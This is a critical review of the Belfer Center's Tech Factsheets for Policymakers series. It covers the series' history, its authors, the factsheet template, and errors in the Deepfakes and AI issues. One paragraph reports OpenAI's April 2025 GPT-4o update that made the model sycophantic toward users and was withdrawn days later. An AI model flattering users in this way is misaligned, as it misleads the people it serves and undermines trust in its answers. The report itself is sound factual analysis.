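# The Belfer Center's Tech Factsheets for Policymakers

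## Who made the series and what it covered

The Tech Factsheets for Policymakers are short explainers on emerging technologies for US officials and their staff. The Technology and Public Purpose Project (TAPP) published them between 2019 and 2023. TAPP was part of the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, which describes itself as the hub of Harvard Kennedy School's work on international security, environmental and resource issues, and science and technology policy. The series had at least fourteen issues, including three on artificial intelligence (AI) in general. The last two appeared under a new name, Technology Primers for Policymakers.

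### Ash Carter's case for the project

Ash Carter, a physicist who served as US Secretary of Defense from 2015 to 2017, set up TAPP in 2018 while directing the Belfer Center. In an October 2020 Belfer Center press release, Carter recalled that on leaving the Pentagon he wondered what the most important thing left to do was, and decided it was to "get the good without the bad" out of technology. The release mistakenly gives the project's name as "Technology and Public Policy". The last word should be "Purpose", which Carter had chosen with some care.

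Carter (2018), in *Shaping Disruptive Technological Change for Public Good*, explained the choice to the Aspen Strategy Group, a foreign-policy forum. "Public policy" suggests things that governments do, and Carter thought governments could no longer do the job alone. The physicists who taught Carter came out of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and many later spent years on arms control, missile defence and reactor safety. In their day most of the important technology came from America, much of it from in or near government. By 2018 technology was commercial and global, so some of the moral guidance would have to come from entrepreneurs and companies. Carter doubted that the digital industry was ready to give it. In Carter's account, the industry's culture grew out of the counterculture, and people in it distrusted government and expected the public good to emerge by itself.

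Carter's main evidence that it does not emerge by itself was the move from farm to factory. That move left most people better off, but only after decades, and only alongside child labour laws, compulsory schooling, boards of public health, the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, investigative journalism and trade unions. This is good evidence against leaving matters to the market. It is weaker support for Carter's view that companies should also share the work of governing, because none of these reforms involved an industry restraining itself. The atomic scientists are a better example of that, though much of their later work was for or with the state.

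The lecture also shows why a project like this might write explainers for officials. Carter was scathing about the 2018 hearings at which members of Congress questioned Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, and wished that members had been as poorly prepared when they questioned the Secretary of Defense about war. Early in his career, Carter worked for the Office of Technology Assessment, a small agency that studied technical subjects for members until Congress abolished it in the 1990s. Before such a hearing, Carter said, the office would have consulted Facebook, its competitors, engineers, lawyers and lobbyists, and then drawn up options that combined regulation with self-regulation. The factsheets are much slighter than that, and TAPP noted in the issues that they were not meant to be exhaustive. But they address the same need, since people who must make decisions about a technology often have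 nobody at hand to explain it.

Carter had firm views on AI. In *America Needs to Align Technology with a Public Purpose* (November 2018), a shorter version of the lecture, he argued that designers of AI systems must make it possible to trace how a system reached a decision, and cited his own Pentagon directive requiring human involvement in any decision to use lethal force. He also called some Google employees' objections to Project Maven, a military AI programme, misplaced. Carter's idea of public purpose, then, included national defence, and in his view technologists who declined to work with the military were falling short of it.

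TAPP summarized this outlook in three principles, which are still on the Belfer Center's *Technology and Public Purpose* page. The first is that technology will advance whatever anyone does, but will not benefit everyone unless people foresee the problems and work on them. The second is that solutions need both government regulation and industry self-governance. The third is that the next generation of technology and policy leaders must continue the work, and that the project should support them.

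The factsheets were one of several activities, and not the largest. The Belfer Center's annual report (2021) gave them a paragraph and also described a fellowship programme, eight working sessions for senior figures in Greater Boston and a new initiative on internet governance. Apart from Carter and his assistant, TAPP's staff that year were a director who left in August, an associate director, a project manager and two research assistants.

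### The issues

The first issues date from June 2019. *Technology Factsheet: Machine Learning* (Robinson and Herbert-Voss, 2019) covered building computer models by fitting them to data instead of writing every rule by hand. Kim, Lee and Zazo (2019) wrote about the Internet of Things, the networks of everyday and industrial devices that sense their surroundings and communicate. Winterberg, Shachar and colleagues (2019) wrote about genome editing. In January 2020 TAPP added *Artificial Intelligence* (Santus, Christin and Jayaram, 2020) and *Gene Drives* (Lunshof, Shachar and Edison, 2020). Gene drives are genetic elements that pass to more than the usual half of an organism's offspring and can therefore spread a trait through a wild population.

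Four more factsheets followed in spring 2020. *5G* (Yen, Simpson and Gorman, 2020) describes the fifth generation of mobile networks, and *Deepfakes* (Davis, Wiggins and Donovan, 2020) describes synthetic video and audio that passes for real. *Synthetic Biology* (O'Leary, Silver and colleagues, 2020) covers the engineering of living organisms. The fourth covers quantum computing, and the Belfer Center credits it to Akhil Iyer.

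The next batch had three factsheets. *Differential Privacy* (Gandhi and Jayanti 2020) covers a mathematical standard that limits what published data can reveal about any one person. Remler and Das (2020) cover batteries. *Vaccine Platforms* (Cushing and Jayanti 2021) covers reusable carriers into which developers insert a component specific to each disease. The Center labels all three "Fall 2020" but listed them among its 2021 publications, and *Vaccine Platforms* has a 2021 copyright line. Probably the label refers to the batch, and readers got the issues some months later. The delay left the vaccine factsheet out of date. Cushing and Jayanti wrote that no nucleic acid vaccine, the kind made from DNA or RNA, was on the market, but by the end of 2020 US regulators had authorised two against COVID-19 for emergency use.

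After a gap of about two years, Abail, Nadadur and colleagues (2023) updated the two earlier AI factsheets and merged them into one primer, *Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning*. In June 2023 TAPP published a second primer, *Technology Primer: Post-Quantum Cryptography*, on encryption that should withstand an attack by a quantum computer.

| Date | Issue | Authors or contributors | Editors and reviewers |
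|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Machine Learning | Amy Robinson, Ariel Herbert-Voss | Editor: Bogdan Belei |
| June 2019 | Internet of Things | Nathaniel Kim, Insup Lee, Javier Zazo | Editor: Bogdan Belei |
| June 2019 | Genome Editing | Susan Winterberg, Carmel Shachar, Jeantine Lunshof, Joshua Grolman | Editor: Bogdan Belei |
| January 2020 | Artificial Intelligence | Enrico Santus, Nicolas Christin, Harshini Jayaram | Editor: Amritha Jayanti |
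| January 2020 | Gene Drives | Jeantine Lunshof, Carmel Shachar, Rey Edison | Editor: Amritha Jayanti |
| Spring 2020 | 5G | Hugo Yen, David Simpson, Lindsay Gorman | Editor: Amritha Jayanti |
| Spring 2020 | Deepfakes | Raina Davis, Chris Wiggins, Joan Donovan | Editor: Amritha Jayanti |
| Spring 2020 | Synthetic Biology | Colin O'Leary, Pam Silver, Edward van Opstal, Michelle Rozo | Editor: Amritha Jayanti |
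| Spring 2020 | Quantum Computing | Akhil Iyer | Emma Rosenfeld, Mikhail Lukin, William Oliver (probably contributors) |
| Fall 2020, released 2021 | Differential Privacy | Raina Gandhi, Amritha Jayanti | Reviewers: Alexandra Wood, Michael Hawes |
| Fall 2020, released 2021 | Battery Technology | Daniel Remler, Supratim Das | None in the Center's citation |
| Fall 2020, released 2021 | Vaccine Platforms | Tess Cushing, Amritha Jayanti | Reviewers: Amesh Adalja, Galit Alter, Aaron Schmidt |
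| 6 April 2023 | Artificial Intelligence & Machine Learning | Issam Eddine Abail, Gopal Nadadur, Enrico Santus, Ariel Higuchi, Amritha Jayanti | Reviewers: Nicolas Christin, Susan Ritchie, Daniel Zhang |
| 23 June 2023 | Post-Quantum Cryptography | Andrew Trzcisnki, Sreya Vaidyanathan, Ariel Higuchi, Amritha Jayanti | Boaz Barak, Lily Chen, Jack Hidary, Vinod Vaikuntanathan (probably reviewers) |

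The list may be missing an issue, since the Belfer Center files 167 items of all kinds under TAPP's research. In 2021 TAPP reported doing research for five more factsheets, on floating offshore wind, brain-computer interfaces, satellite constellations, data dividends (payments to people for the use of their data) and anti-ageing drugs. None of the five appears to have been published, and no factsheet on semiconductors has been found.

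Carter's 2018 lecture sorted the problems of technological change into three groups: digital technology, biotechnology, and jobs and training. The series covers these unevenly, with nine of its fourteen issues on digital subjects, four on biology and one on batteries. No issue is about jobs and training, although the 2023 AI primer touches on work under public purpose considerations, the part of an issue on how a technology may serve or harm the public.

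### Authors, editors and reviewers

People at Harvard, including students, wrote most of the factsheets with specialists from elsewhere, and someone from TAPP edited them. *5G*, which is typical of the 2020 issues, brought together Yen of Harvard, Simpson of Virginia Tech and Gorman of the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a policy group. Two of the four contributors to *Synthetic Biology* worked at the US Defense Department. Bogdan Belei edited the 2019 issues, and Amritha Jayanti took over in January 2020.

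The arrangement changed between the 2020 and 2023 AI issues. The contributors in 2020 were Santus of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Christin of Carnegie Mellon University and Jayaram of Harvard. By 2023 TAPP called the writers authors. They were Santus, by then at the financial data company Bloomberg; Nadadur of the Asia Group, a consultancy; and, from Harvard Kennedy School, Abail, Jayanti and Higuchi, who led the primers project. The reviewers were Christin, Susan Ritchie of the US-India Strategic Partnership Forum and Daniel Zhang of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence.

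The series had named reviewers before 2023. *Differential Privacy* had two, one of them from the US Census Bureau, which uses the technique, and *Vaccine Platforms* had three, from Johns Hopkins and Harvard. The reviewers were not always independent of the work, as reviewers at a scientific journal are supposed to be. Christin reviewed a primer that derives partly from a factsheet Christin had helped write. Amesh Adalja reviewed *Vaccine Platforms*, which repeatedly cites a report by Adalja and colleagues. Similarly, the table in *Deepfakes* that ranks fakes from crude to sophisticated comes from a report co-written by Donovan, a contributor. None of this is improper, and a short explainer benefits from involving the people who did the research. But an issue may give one group's view of a subject, and the reviewers were not always well placed to notice.

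An issue's title page is a better source for its credits than the Center's website. The recommended citations there put several kinds of helper under "edited by". The citation for *5G* lists Yen as the only author, and Simpson and Gorman as editors beside Jayanti. The citation for the AI primer by Eddine Abail and colleagues lists its three reviewers as editors. The four people listed as editors of the cryptography primer were therefore probably its reviewers; the citation gives no affiliations for them or for the authors. The website also names the lead author of *Deepfakes* as Raina Johnson instead of Raina Davis.

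Under a standard disclaimer in the factsheets, all statements and views are the authors' own and are not endorsed by Harvard University, the Kennedy School or the Belfer Center. TAPP extended this disclaimer to the reviewers and their organisations in the 2023 AI primer. It would therefore be wrong to describe any view or recommendation in the series as Harvard's or the Belfer Center's, even though the Center's name is at the foot of the pages and TAPP chose the subjects.

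### The new name and the end of the project

The series changed its name more than once. Its title pages read "Technology Factsheet Series" in January 2020 and "Tech Factsheets for Policymakers" the following spring. "Technology Primers for Policymakers" was in use by April 2023. In the AI primer, TAPP gave no reason for the last change and said only that the new document combined and updated two "fact sheets".

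Carter, the project's founder, died in 2022, and the AI primer lists him as faculty primary investigator "in memoriam". The project continued for at least some months after his death. The cryptography primer came out in June 2023, and in July the Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative, which TAPP had launched with another Kennedy School centre, acknowledged TAPP's contribution to its final report.

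The Belfer Center now describes TAPP in the past tense, as a project that "worked to ensure" that technology served the public good, but the project's page gives no closing date or reason. The project may have ended because of Carter's death, given the timing and the fact that he had founded it and led it throughout, but this is an inference. The Center has continued its interest in the field through its *Emerging Technology, Scientific Advancement, and Global Policy* programme, which invites senior technologists from the private sector to Harvard as fellows.

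## How a factsheet is put together

The 2020 issues share a six-part template. It starts with a one-page executive summary, followed by a definition with a technical overview, a survey of applications and the market, a list of current law, the public purpose considerations, and an appendix of key questions. The table shows which pages each part fills in five issues.

| Part | Deepfakes | 5G | Differential Privacy | Artificial Intelligence (2020) | AI & Machine Learning (2023) |
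|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Definition and technical overview | 2–4 | 2–5 | 2–5 | 1–4 | 2–8 |
| Applications and market | 5–7 | 6–7 | 6–8 | 4–6 | 9–11 |
| Current law and policy | 7–9 | 7–10 | 8–9 | 7–9 | 12–20 |
| Public purpose considerations | 9–11 | 10–12 | 10 | 10–12 | 21–26 |
| Key questions | 12 | 13–14 | 11–12 | 13–15 | none |

*Deepfakes* is a good issue to follow through the template, because it is short and several of its claims are easy to check.

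### The Deepfakes issue, part by part

The executive summary is for an official who will read only one page. In it, Davis and colleagues explain that deepfakes come from deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) and often aim to deceive. They mention the first federal legislation, note that experts disagree about how serious the problem is, and finally urge legislators to engage with it more deeply.

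The definition includes a scale from "cheap fakes" to deepfakes. Cheap fakes include presenting real footage under a false description, hiring a lookalike, and slowing a video down to change how the speaker comes across. Lip-synching and face replacement are further along the scale, and at the far end software generates a new face without a source image. This is probably the most useful page in the issue for anyone drafting a bill, since a law that covered only deep learning would not apply to cheap fakes.

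The technical overview explains generative adversarial networks, which pair two neural networks. The generator turns random input into an image. The discriminator scores the image from zero (very probably fake) to one (very probably real), and the generator adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the score of its next image. Training continues until the discriminator can no longer tell fakes from real images, and in the ideal case it scores every image 0.5. The explanation is clear, but a reader could miss that the discriminator is trained alongside the generator, on both real and generated images, and that the fakes get better because both networks improve.

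Davis and colleagues also describe autoencoders, in which an encoder compresses a face into a code and a decoder rebuilds a face from it. To swap faces, a program encodes one person's face and decodes the result with the other person's decoder. They mistakenly describe a separate encoder for each person. Face-swapping programs normally train one encoder on both people, because otherwise the second decoder could not use the first person's code.

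The same part contains the issue's worst forecast. Davis and colleagues define a "perfect deepfake" as one that no expert or algorithm could distinguish from real footage, and report that "some experts" expected it by the end of 2020. They cite WBUR's *Perfect Deepfake Tech Could Arrive Sooner Than Expected* (2019), a radio interview with one expert, Hao Li of the University of Southern California. Li said in October 2019 that perfect deepfakes could be as little as six to twelve months away, down from his earlier estimate of two to three years. Davis and colleagues leave out that Li also said nobody needs deepfakes to spread disinformation and that they were not the real threat. Days later Fortune (2019) reported that most deepfakes were still not good enough to fool most people.

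The forecast was too early, as most fakes still had detectable flaws at the end of 2020. It was also a poor forecast to give an official because it is so hard to check. Davis and colleagues themselves point out that no detector could confirm that a fake was perfect, so people would have to trust the developer's claim that it was.

### The figures and examples

The survey of applications gives officials a sense of who uses a technology and for what. *Deepfakes* lists nine uses, good and bad, including satire, advertising, blackmail and rebuilding the voices of people who have lost their speech to motor neurone disease. It also reports that 96 percent of an estimated 15,000 deepfakes online were pornographic, a figure from Deeptrace, a company that worked on detecting deepfakes. Patrini (2019), in *Mapping the Deepfake Landscape*, gives Deeptrace's count as 14,678 videos, almost double the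 number seven months earlier. All of Deeptrace's sources were on the English-speaking internet, so the true total was probably higher.

Davis and colleagues write that this abuse falls disproportionately on women and minorities. For women, this understates the findings of Deeptrace's report. Henry Ajder, the report's lead author, told IEEE Spectrum in *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* that the team had found no pornographic deepfakes of men.

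Another figure, $243,000, is the sum that criminals obtained in 2019 by imitating the voice of a European company's chief executive. The victim's insurer, Euler Hermes, made the case public and, according to Fortune, did so to raise awareness. Davis and colleagues add that such scams rose significantly in 2019 but cite no source. One well-documented case shows that this kind of fraud is possible but is not enough to show that it was common.

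One factsheet gives a misplaced example of political disinformation, a 2018 video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. The comedian Jordan Peele made the video as a warning, and the headline of the article the factsheet cites describes it as a public service announcement about fake news.

### The law that prohibits nothing

A list of current law should tell an official what the government can already do, and the one in *Deepfakes* contains a serious error. Davis and colleagues write that "only one federal statute" prohibits the creation or distribution of deepfakes, and then list the defence authorisation act for 2020. Their description of the act, directly below, mentions no prohibition. That description follows almost word for word a summary in *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law* (2019), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale.

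The text is in the U.S. Code's *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications*. The Director of National Intelligence had 180 days to report to the congressional intelligence committees on how foreign governments use or could use deepfakes. The director must also notify the committees when there is credible evidence of a foreign attempt to use deepfakes against US elections or domestic politics, if someone can attribute the attempt. A separate section set up a prize for detection technology, worth up to $5 million according to the trade news site Biometric Update. These provisions do not ban making or sharing deepfakes.

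An official who relied on that sentence would have thought that a federal ban existed and perhaps that a new one was unnecessary. The list of pending bills is a better guide to where Congress stood. Of the four, only the DEEPFAKES Accountability Act would have restricted what people could do, by requiring disclosures and watermarks, creating criminal penalties and letting victims sue. The others called for research, reports or a study. The existing prohibitions were state laws. California and Texas had restricted deepfakes shortly before elections, and Virginia had extended its revenge pornography law to cover them.

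The strongest federal restrictions since then cover sexual images. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The act does not ban deepfakes in general. In 2022, Congress dropped the annual updates from the 2019 reporting requirement. Detection remains unreliable in 2026 because detectors tend to be less accurate on fakes from generators that were not in their training data.

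### Two meanings of the liar's dividend

The considerations describe what could go wrong. *Deepfakes* lists eight, some of them practical. For example, platforms usually remove a fake only after people have seen it, and forensic tools take enough time and money that agencies need rules about when to use them.

The treatment of the "liar's dividend" is more confused. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term, and their 2019 paper *Deep Fakes* explains it as a benefit to people who deny the truth. Once the public knows that video can be faked, someone caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as a deepfake. The dividend therefore grows as public education about deepfakes succeeds.

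Davis and colleagues instead define the liar's dividend as a side effect of fact-checking, in which debunking a fake prolongs its life and makes its truth seem open to debate. They took this definition from Kelly McBride's 2019 report for Poynter, a journalism institute, on a talk by Yasmin Green of the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. (They credit the report to Kevin Benz, whom Poynter had first named as its author by mistake.) The factsheet lists Chesney and Citron's idea as a separate consideration called "denial of authenticity". Its example is Donald Trump, who acknowledged the "Access Hollywood" recording in 2016 and later questioned whether it was real.

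Confusing the two problems matters because they call for different responses. If debunking spreads a fake, fact-checkers should choose their targets carefully. If awareness of deepfakes helps liars, the remedy is a reliable way to authenticate real footage, and warning the public also does some harm. The second problem has become familiar. Poynter (2026) describes politicians and even police who dismiss photos and videos as fake.

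### From considerations to questions

The appendix turns the considerations into questions that an official can use. *Deepfakes* has nine entries under three headings: trust and truth, consumer protection and privacy, and national security and democracy. The entries include questions about how to signal to consumers that content is a deepfake, how to improve regulation while upholding the First Amendment, and how important attribution is in dealing with threats.

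None of the nine questions on the last page mentions pornography or its victims. Davis and colleagues discuss the subject under both applications and privacy, but an official who took only the last page into a hearing would not be prompted to raise it. The questions reflect the public debate of an election year more than the evidence on the issue.

### What stays fixed and what varies

*5G*, also from spring 2020, has the same six parts in the same order, but Yen and colleagues adapt them to a technology that is mostly infrastructure. They add passages on related technologies, such as the new generation of Wi-Fi, and on the limitations of existing 5G networks. The governance part covers industry bodies as well as governments, because companies define much of 5G through technical standards. The factsheet lists twelve considerations, from supply chains to rural access.

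The factsheets differ most in their questions. There are 28 entries, and a company could answer many of them with a date or a document. Two of the questions are whether network providers have had cybersecurity testing in the past six months and which data on the network will be encrypted. The deepfake questions are mostly for policymakers to ask themselves.

Yen and colleagues also give opinions more freely. They write that one act, framed as a security measure, is more about pushing out Chinese competitors than about fixing identifiable vulnerabilities, and that US withdrawal from a standards body helped China dominate it. The checking was no stricter. They give network speeds in gigabytes per second where the standards use gigabits, which overstates the speeds eightfold.

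Factsheets depart further from the template when a technology has no law of its own. Gandhi and Jayanti found no regulation specific to differential privacy, so they list related privacy laws and explain that these fit badly because they protect "personally identifiable" information, a concept that differential privacy does not depend on. Their factsheet has only two considerations, both about the balance between privacy and useful data.

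### The 2023 format

The 2023 AI primer has 27 numbered pages, compared with 15 in the AI factsheet by Santus and colleagues. The primer has a table of contents and four numbered parts. Half of the extra length is in the part on strategies and regulations, which grew from three pages to nine and covers countries including Australia and Russia.

Abail and colleagues tried to help readers with little time. They tell anyone interested mainly in products to skip the mechanics of AI, and say that the different ways machines learn are "not necessarily actionable" for policymakers. Each of the four parts has a "Key Insights" box with two or three points, but the boxes are uneven. In the one on products, they say little more than that AI has many uses and that large companies and universities are investing in it. In the one on regulation, they recommend a comprehensive AI strategy, which they say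 the United States needs to prioritise if it is to lead in writing international rules. They do not describe what the strategy should contain, or what the many existing US strategies they list fail to do.

The primer omits the 2020 appendix of questions, and TAPP did not explain why. A few questions remain in the passage on intellectual property, such as who should be liable when an AI system produces infringing content. These are about what the law should be, whereas the 2020 appendix also had questions to ask the developer of a particular system. The boxes help an official remember what the primer covers, but they do not replace the questions for developers or help the official prepare for a meeting.

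### Asking instead of recommending

Questions suit a document like this because contributors from a university, a policy group and a government department can agree on them even when they would disagree about the answers, and officials of either party can use them. Questions also go out of date more slowly. The account of federal law in *Deepfakes* was wrong on the day it came out and is now also out of date, but its question about free speech is as hard to answer as it was in 2020. In a hearing, a question like the one about cybersecurity testing lets someone without technical training get a specific answer from a company.

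But an official also has to judge the answer, and the appendices do not help with that. Yen and colleagues ask whether providers have had security tests and "to what extent", but do not say what a good test would involve.

Chesney and Citron go further on the questions that Davis and colleagues leave open. On free speech, they argue that a flat ban on deepfakes would be undesirable because it would cover harmless editing and parody. They also argue that a ban would probably be unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that falsity alone does not remove First Amendment protection. Narrow laws against harmful fakes, such as those used for fraud, could still be constitutional. On attribution, they point out that victims cannot sue a creator they cannot identify, which is a reason to consider holding platforms liable instead.

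They therefore propose amending Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. A platform would keep its immunity only if it took "reasonable steps" against illegal uses. They acknowledge that this might lead platforms to remove lawful speech, and suggest limits such as caps on damages and an expiry date. This gives legislators a specific proposal to consider, whereas Davis and colleagues describe Section 230 in one sentence and don't discuss whether to change it.

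That omission is also a reason to doubt that the questions are neutral. Whoever writes the list decides what an official will think to raise, and readers are less likely to notice a missing question than a bad recommendation. Some questions also lean towards an answer. For example, Yen and colleagues ask whether Chinese companies have used standards organisations to favour their own technologies.

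The series never strictly avoided giving advice. In their summary, Gandhi and Jayanti call for an urgent update of the US privacy framework, and in the appendix they ask which legal concepts should underpin it. Combining a recommendation with open questions works better than either alone, because the reader learns what they want and which parts they have not worked out. Listing policy options, as the Office of Technology Assessment did, is another way to inform officials without choosing for them. Even two or three options under each question, with the main argument for and against each, would have helped officials judge the replies.

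## What the AI issues say about the technology and its risks

AI changed a great deal while TAPP was publishing its three general issues on the subject. The 2023 primer came out four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, but much of its wording dates from 2020, and some of that wording was already out of date.

### Defining and sorting AI

In the 2020 factsheet, Santus and colleagues define AI as the theory and practice of using machines, mostly computer programs, for work that would normally take a human mind. Abail and colleagues kept this definition almost unchanged in 2023. Both teams acknowledge that no definition is universally accepted. This one would be difficult to use in a statute, because people tend to stop thinking of a task as needing intelligence once machines do it routinely.

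The definition of machine learning changed more. Robinson and Herbert-Voss describe it as the automatic extraction of meaningful information from data with statistical algorithms, sometimes without human guidance. Abail and colleagues added its driving principle, that "historical patterns are likely to reappear in the future". This is more useful to an official because it suggests distrusting a system when conditions have changed or when nobody wants to repeat the past. Their list of uses is vaguer, though, with only "administrative applications" in the 2023 summary where Robinson and Herbert-Voss had named risk assessments in the justice system.

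The issues classify AI by scope, approach and how it learns. Scope separates narrow AI, which does one task, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can move between domains.

The approaches to AI are symbolic reasoning, classic machine learning and deep learning. In symbolic reasoning, people write knowledge as explicit rules. Classic machine learning finds statistical links between features, such as colour or size, and an expected output. Deep learning works from raw data, and its layers of artificial neurons learn their own representations of it. In an image recogniser, for example, the first layer might represent colours, the second edges and the last shapes. Abail and colleagues explain that the approach affects how well people can understand a system's decisions. A person can read a rule but cannot easily interpret millions of numerical weights.

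Supervised learning uses examples that people have labelled, such as emails marked as spam. Unsupervised learning looks for similarities in unlabelled data, and weakly supervised learning saves money by partly automating the labelling. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error and receives a reward when it succeeds. Adversarial learning trains two models against each other, as in the networks behind many deepfakes.

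The 2023 list leaves out the method behind ChatGPT. Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of unlabelled writing, then adjust it using human feedback. Abail and colleagues mention "autoregressive models", the relevant type, without explaining them. They also repeat the 2020 judgement that supervised approaches generally outperform unsupervised ones, although ChatGPT, the best-known AI product at the time, got most of its ability from unlabelled text.

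### Errors in the technical account

Abail and colleagues wrongly give DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, as an example of adversarial learning. In *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues describe how they built the first version. They trained an autoencoder to compress each image into a grid of 1,024 tokens, each with one of 8,192 possible values. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, on 250 million pairs of images and text. Given a caption, the transformer predicts the image tokens one after another, and a decoder turns them into a picture. DALL-E has no discriminator, the network that a generator is trained against in adversarial learning. When the team compared DALL-E with an adversarial system, DF-GAN, human judges found DALL-E's images more realistic 90 percent of the time.

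The second version of DALL-E, described in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022), used a diffusion model rather than an adversarial network. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. The primer, published a year later, has a box on generative models that lists adversarial networks, variational autoencoders and autoregressive models. The first DALL-E combined a variational autoencoder with an autoregressive model.

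That mistake would probably not have affected anyone's view of policy, but another could have. Abail and colleagues write that developers fine-tune generative models on human feedback, "so the more they are used, the better they get". But using a model does not change it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which developers train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and release it. As Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out, the weights stay the same even if a user tells the model that it did a good job.

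Companies collect users' ratings and train later versions of their models on them, but the later version may be worse. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days later. The company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a training signal. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

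A safety test done before release remains relevant until the developer changes the model. An official who believed the primer might dismiss such a test because they expected the product to change soon, or might expect a faulty product to improve by itself. It is therefore worth asking a developer when it last updated the model and whether it repeated the tests.

The 2023 team corrected one earlier mistake. Santus and colleagues had written that AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the world champion at Go. The primer instead names AlphaGo Lee, the earlier program that beat the leading player Lee Sedol in 2016. But in both editions, the footnote for "robot reporters" (software that writes news) leads to an article about altered street signs that fool image recognition.

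### Narrow AI and "real AGI"

Both editions describe today's AI applications as narrow, meaning that each does one task, such as trading stocks, playing chess or answering complaints. This was a fair description of most products in January 2020. Abail and colleagues repeated it in 2023, adding that the gap between narrow and general AI was shrinking but that "real AGI is still not foreseeable in the near future". They cite no source for this and do not define "real" or "near".

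The description was already doubtful when the primer came out. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), the source of the primer's carbon figures, noted that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, did not need retraining for every new task, unlike smaller models. ChatGPT, which the primer mentions, could draft a letter, explain a law and write computer code. Three weeks before the primer's publication, OpenAI announced GPT-4, which could process both text and images.

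By late 2026 the description was plainly wrong for the leading systems. A single model could write and test software, prove new mathematical theorems and interpret images. Abail and colleagues define AGI as AI that can apply its intelligence more broadly and move between domains, and possibly between modalities such as language and vision. Today's leading models largely meet that definition.

Many researchers use a stricter definition of general intelligence, which requires a system to keep learning from experience. The publication Transformer reports that many see weights that stay fixed after training as a big roadblock to truly general-purpose AI, and perhaps the biggest. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) treats continual learning as the next question for the field. In contrast, *Are we in a continual learning overhang*, an essay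 on the forum LessWrong, argues that the path to AGI may be shorter than expected if current continual learning techniques scale up.

Whether AGI has arrived depends on the definition, but the claim that it was not foreseeable is hard to defend. The primer underestimated the pace of progress, as most people did in early 2023, but it should not have presented one view as settled. A range of expert forecasts would have taken no more space and shown officials how uncertain the timing was.

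### The public purpose considerations

Santus and colleagues list eight concerns. Abail and colleagues kept all eight, extended most of them and added two.

| Concern | 2020 factsheet | Added in the 2023 primer |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Which tasks to automate, and which need human oversight | Nothing of substance |
| Transparency | Nobody can easily tell why a complex system made a decision | Companies keep code secret; police may not tell suspects that facial recognition identified them |
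| Bias | Biased data produce biased systems, such as a résumé screener that prefers men | Biased use, such as predictive policing mainly in poor neighbourhoods |
| Privacy | Companies have reason to collect everything, and can infer illness or suicide risk | Inference of sexual identity |
| Security | Military uses; hacking; altered stop signs that fool a car | Interference that steers a car into oncoming traffic |
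| Labour | Computers replace people, from truck drivers to journalists | Exploitative work; fewer middle-rank jobs; remote management by algorithm |
| False information | Convincing fakes weaken photos and recordings as evidence | Algorithms spread falsehoods to huge audiences; trust in facts declines |
| Monopolization of data | A few companies may control data, computing and AI services | Whether large US technology companies help or hinder competition with China |
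| Environmental footprint | Not listed | Carbon emissions from training large models |
| Intellectual property | Not listed | Copyright in training data; ownership of what a model generates |

The best additions in the 2023 issue concern how people use AI. The 2020 issue treats bias as a fault in the data, which suggests that better data would cure it. The 2023 policing example shows that even an accurate system can be unfair if the police use it mainly on the poor. On labour, Abail and colleagues point to the content moderators, data labellers and safety drivers whose work AI depends on. They also report that some economists argue automation removes mid-level jobs, which makes it harder for people in lower-level jobs to move up.

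On China, the AI issues present both sides of an argument about antitrust policy without endorsing either. Some people see the largest American technology companies as an essential alternative to Chinese ones, while others want stricter enforcement so that domestic competition strengthens the defence industry.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Abail and colleagues write that people of colour accounted for forty percent of false matches by Amazon's facial recognition software. That indicates bias only if they made up a smaller share of the people tested, which the primer does not mention. They did, since the test used photos of members of Congress, about a fifth of whom were people of colour. Both editions also state that "several experts" expect AI to displace jobs but not replace them. The footnote cites a single article, published under the headline that machine learning will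 "redesign, not replace" work. Redesigning a job changes what the worker does, whereas displacement can mean losing the job.

A more serious omission is that neither edition discusses AI that helps someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Both dangers were central to AI policy by 2026. The security entry instead covers military applications and people who interfere with AI systems.

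### Three flights or 460

The new entry on the environment contains the primer's most misleading comparison. Abail and colleagues write that training GPT-3 released an estimated 552 tons of carbon dioxide, equivalent to 460 round-trip flights between San Francisco and New York. That is 1.2 tons per flight, which Patterson and colleagues give as the emissions for a single passenger. They estimate 180 tonnes for the whole jet, so training GPT-3 released about as much as three round trips by a passenger jet. A reader who pictured 460 jets would overestimate the emissions by a factor of about 150.

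Researchers use the same shorthand. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), a paper on an open-source language model, equates 31.73 tonnes with roughly 35 round-trip flights on the same route, or about 0.9 tonnes each. But a specialist is more likely than a congressional aide to realise that a "flight" here means one passenger's seat.

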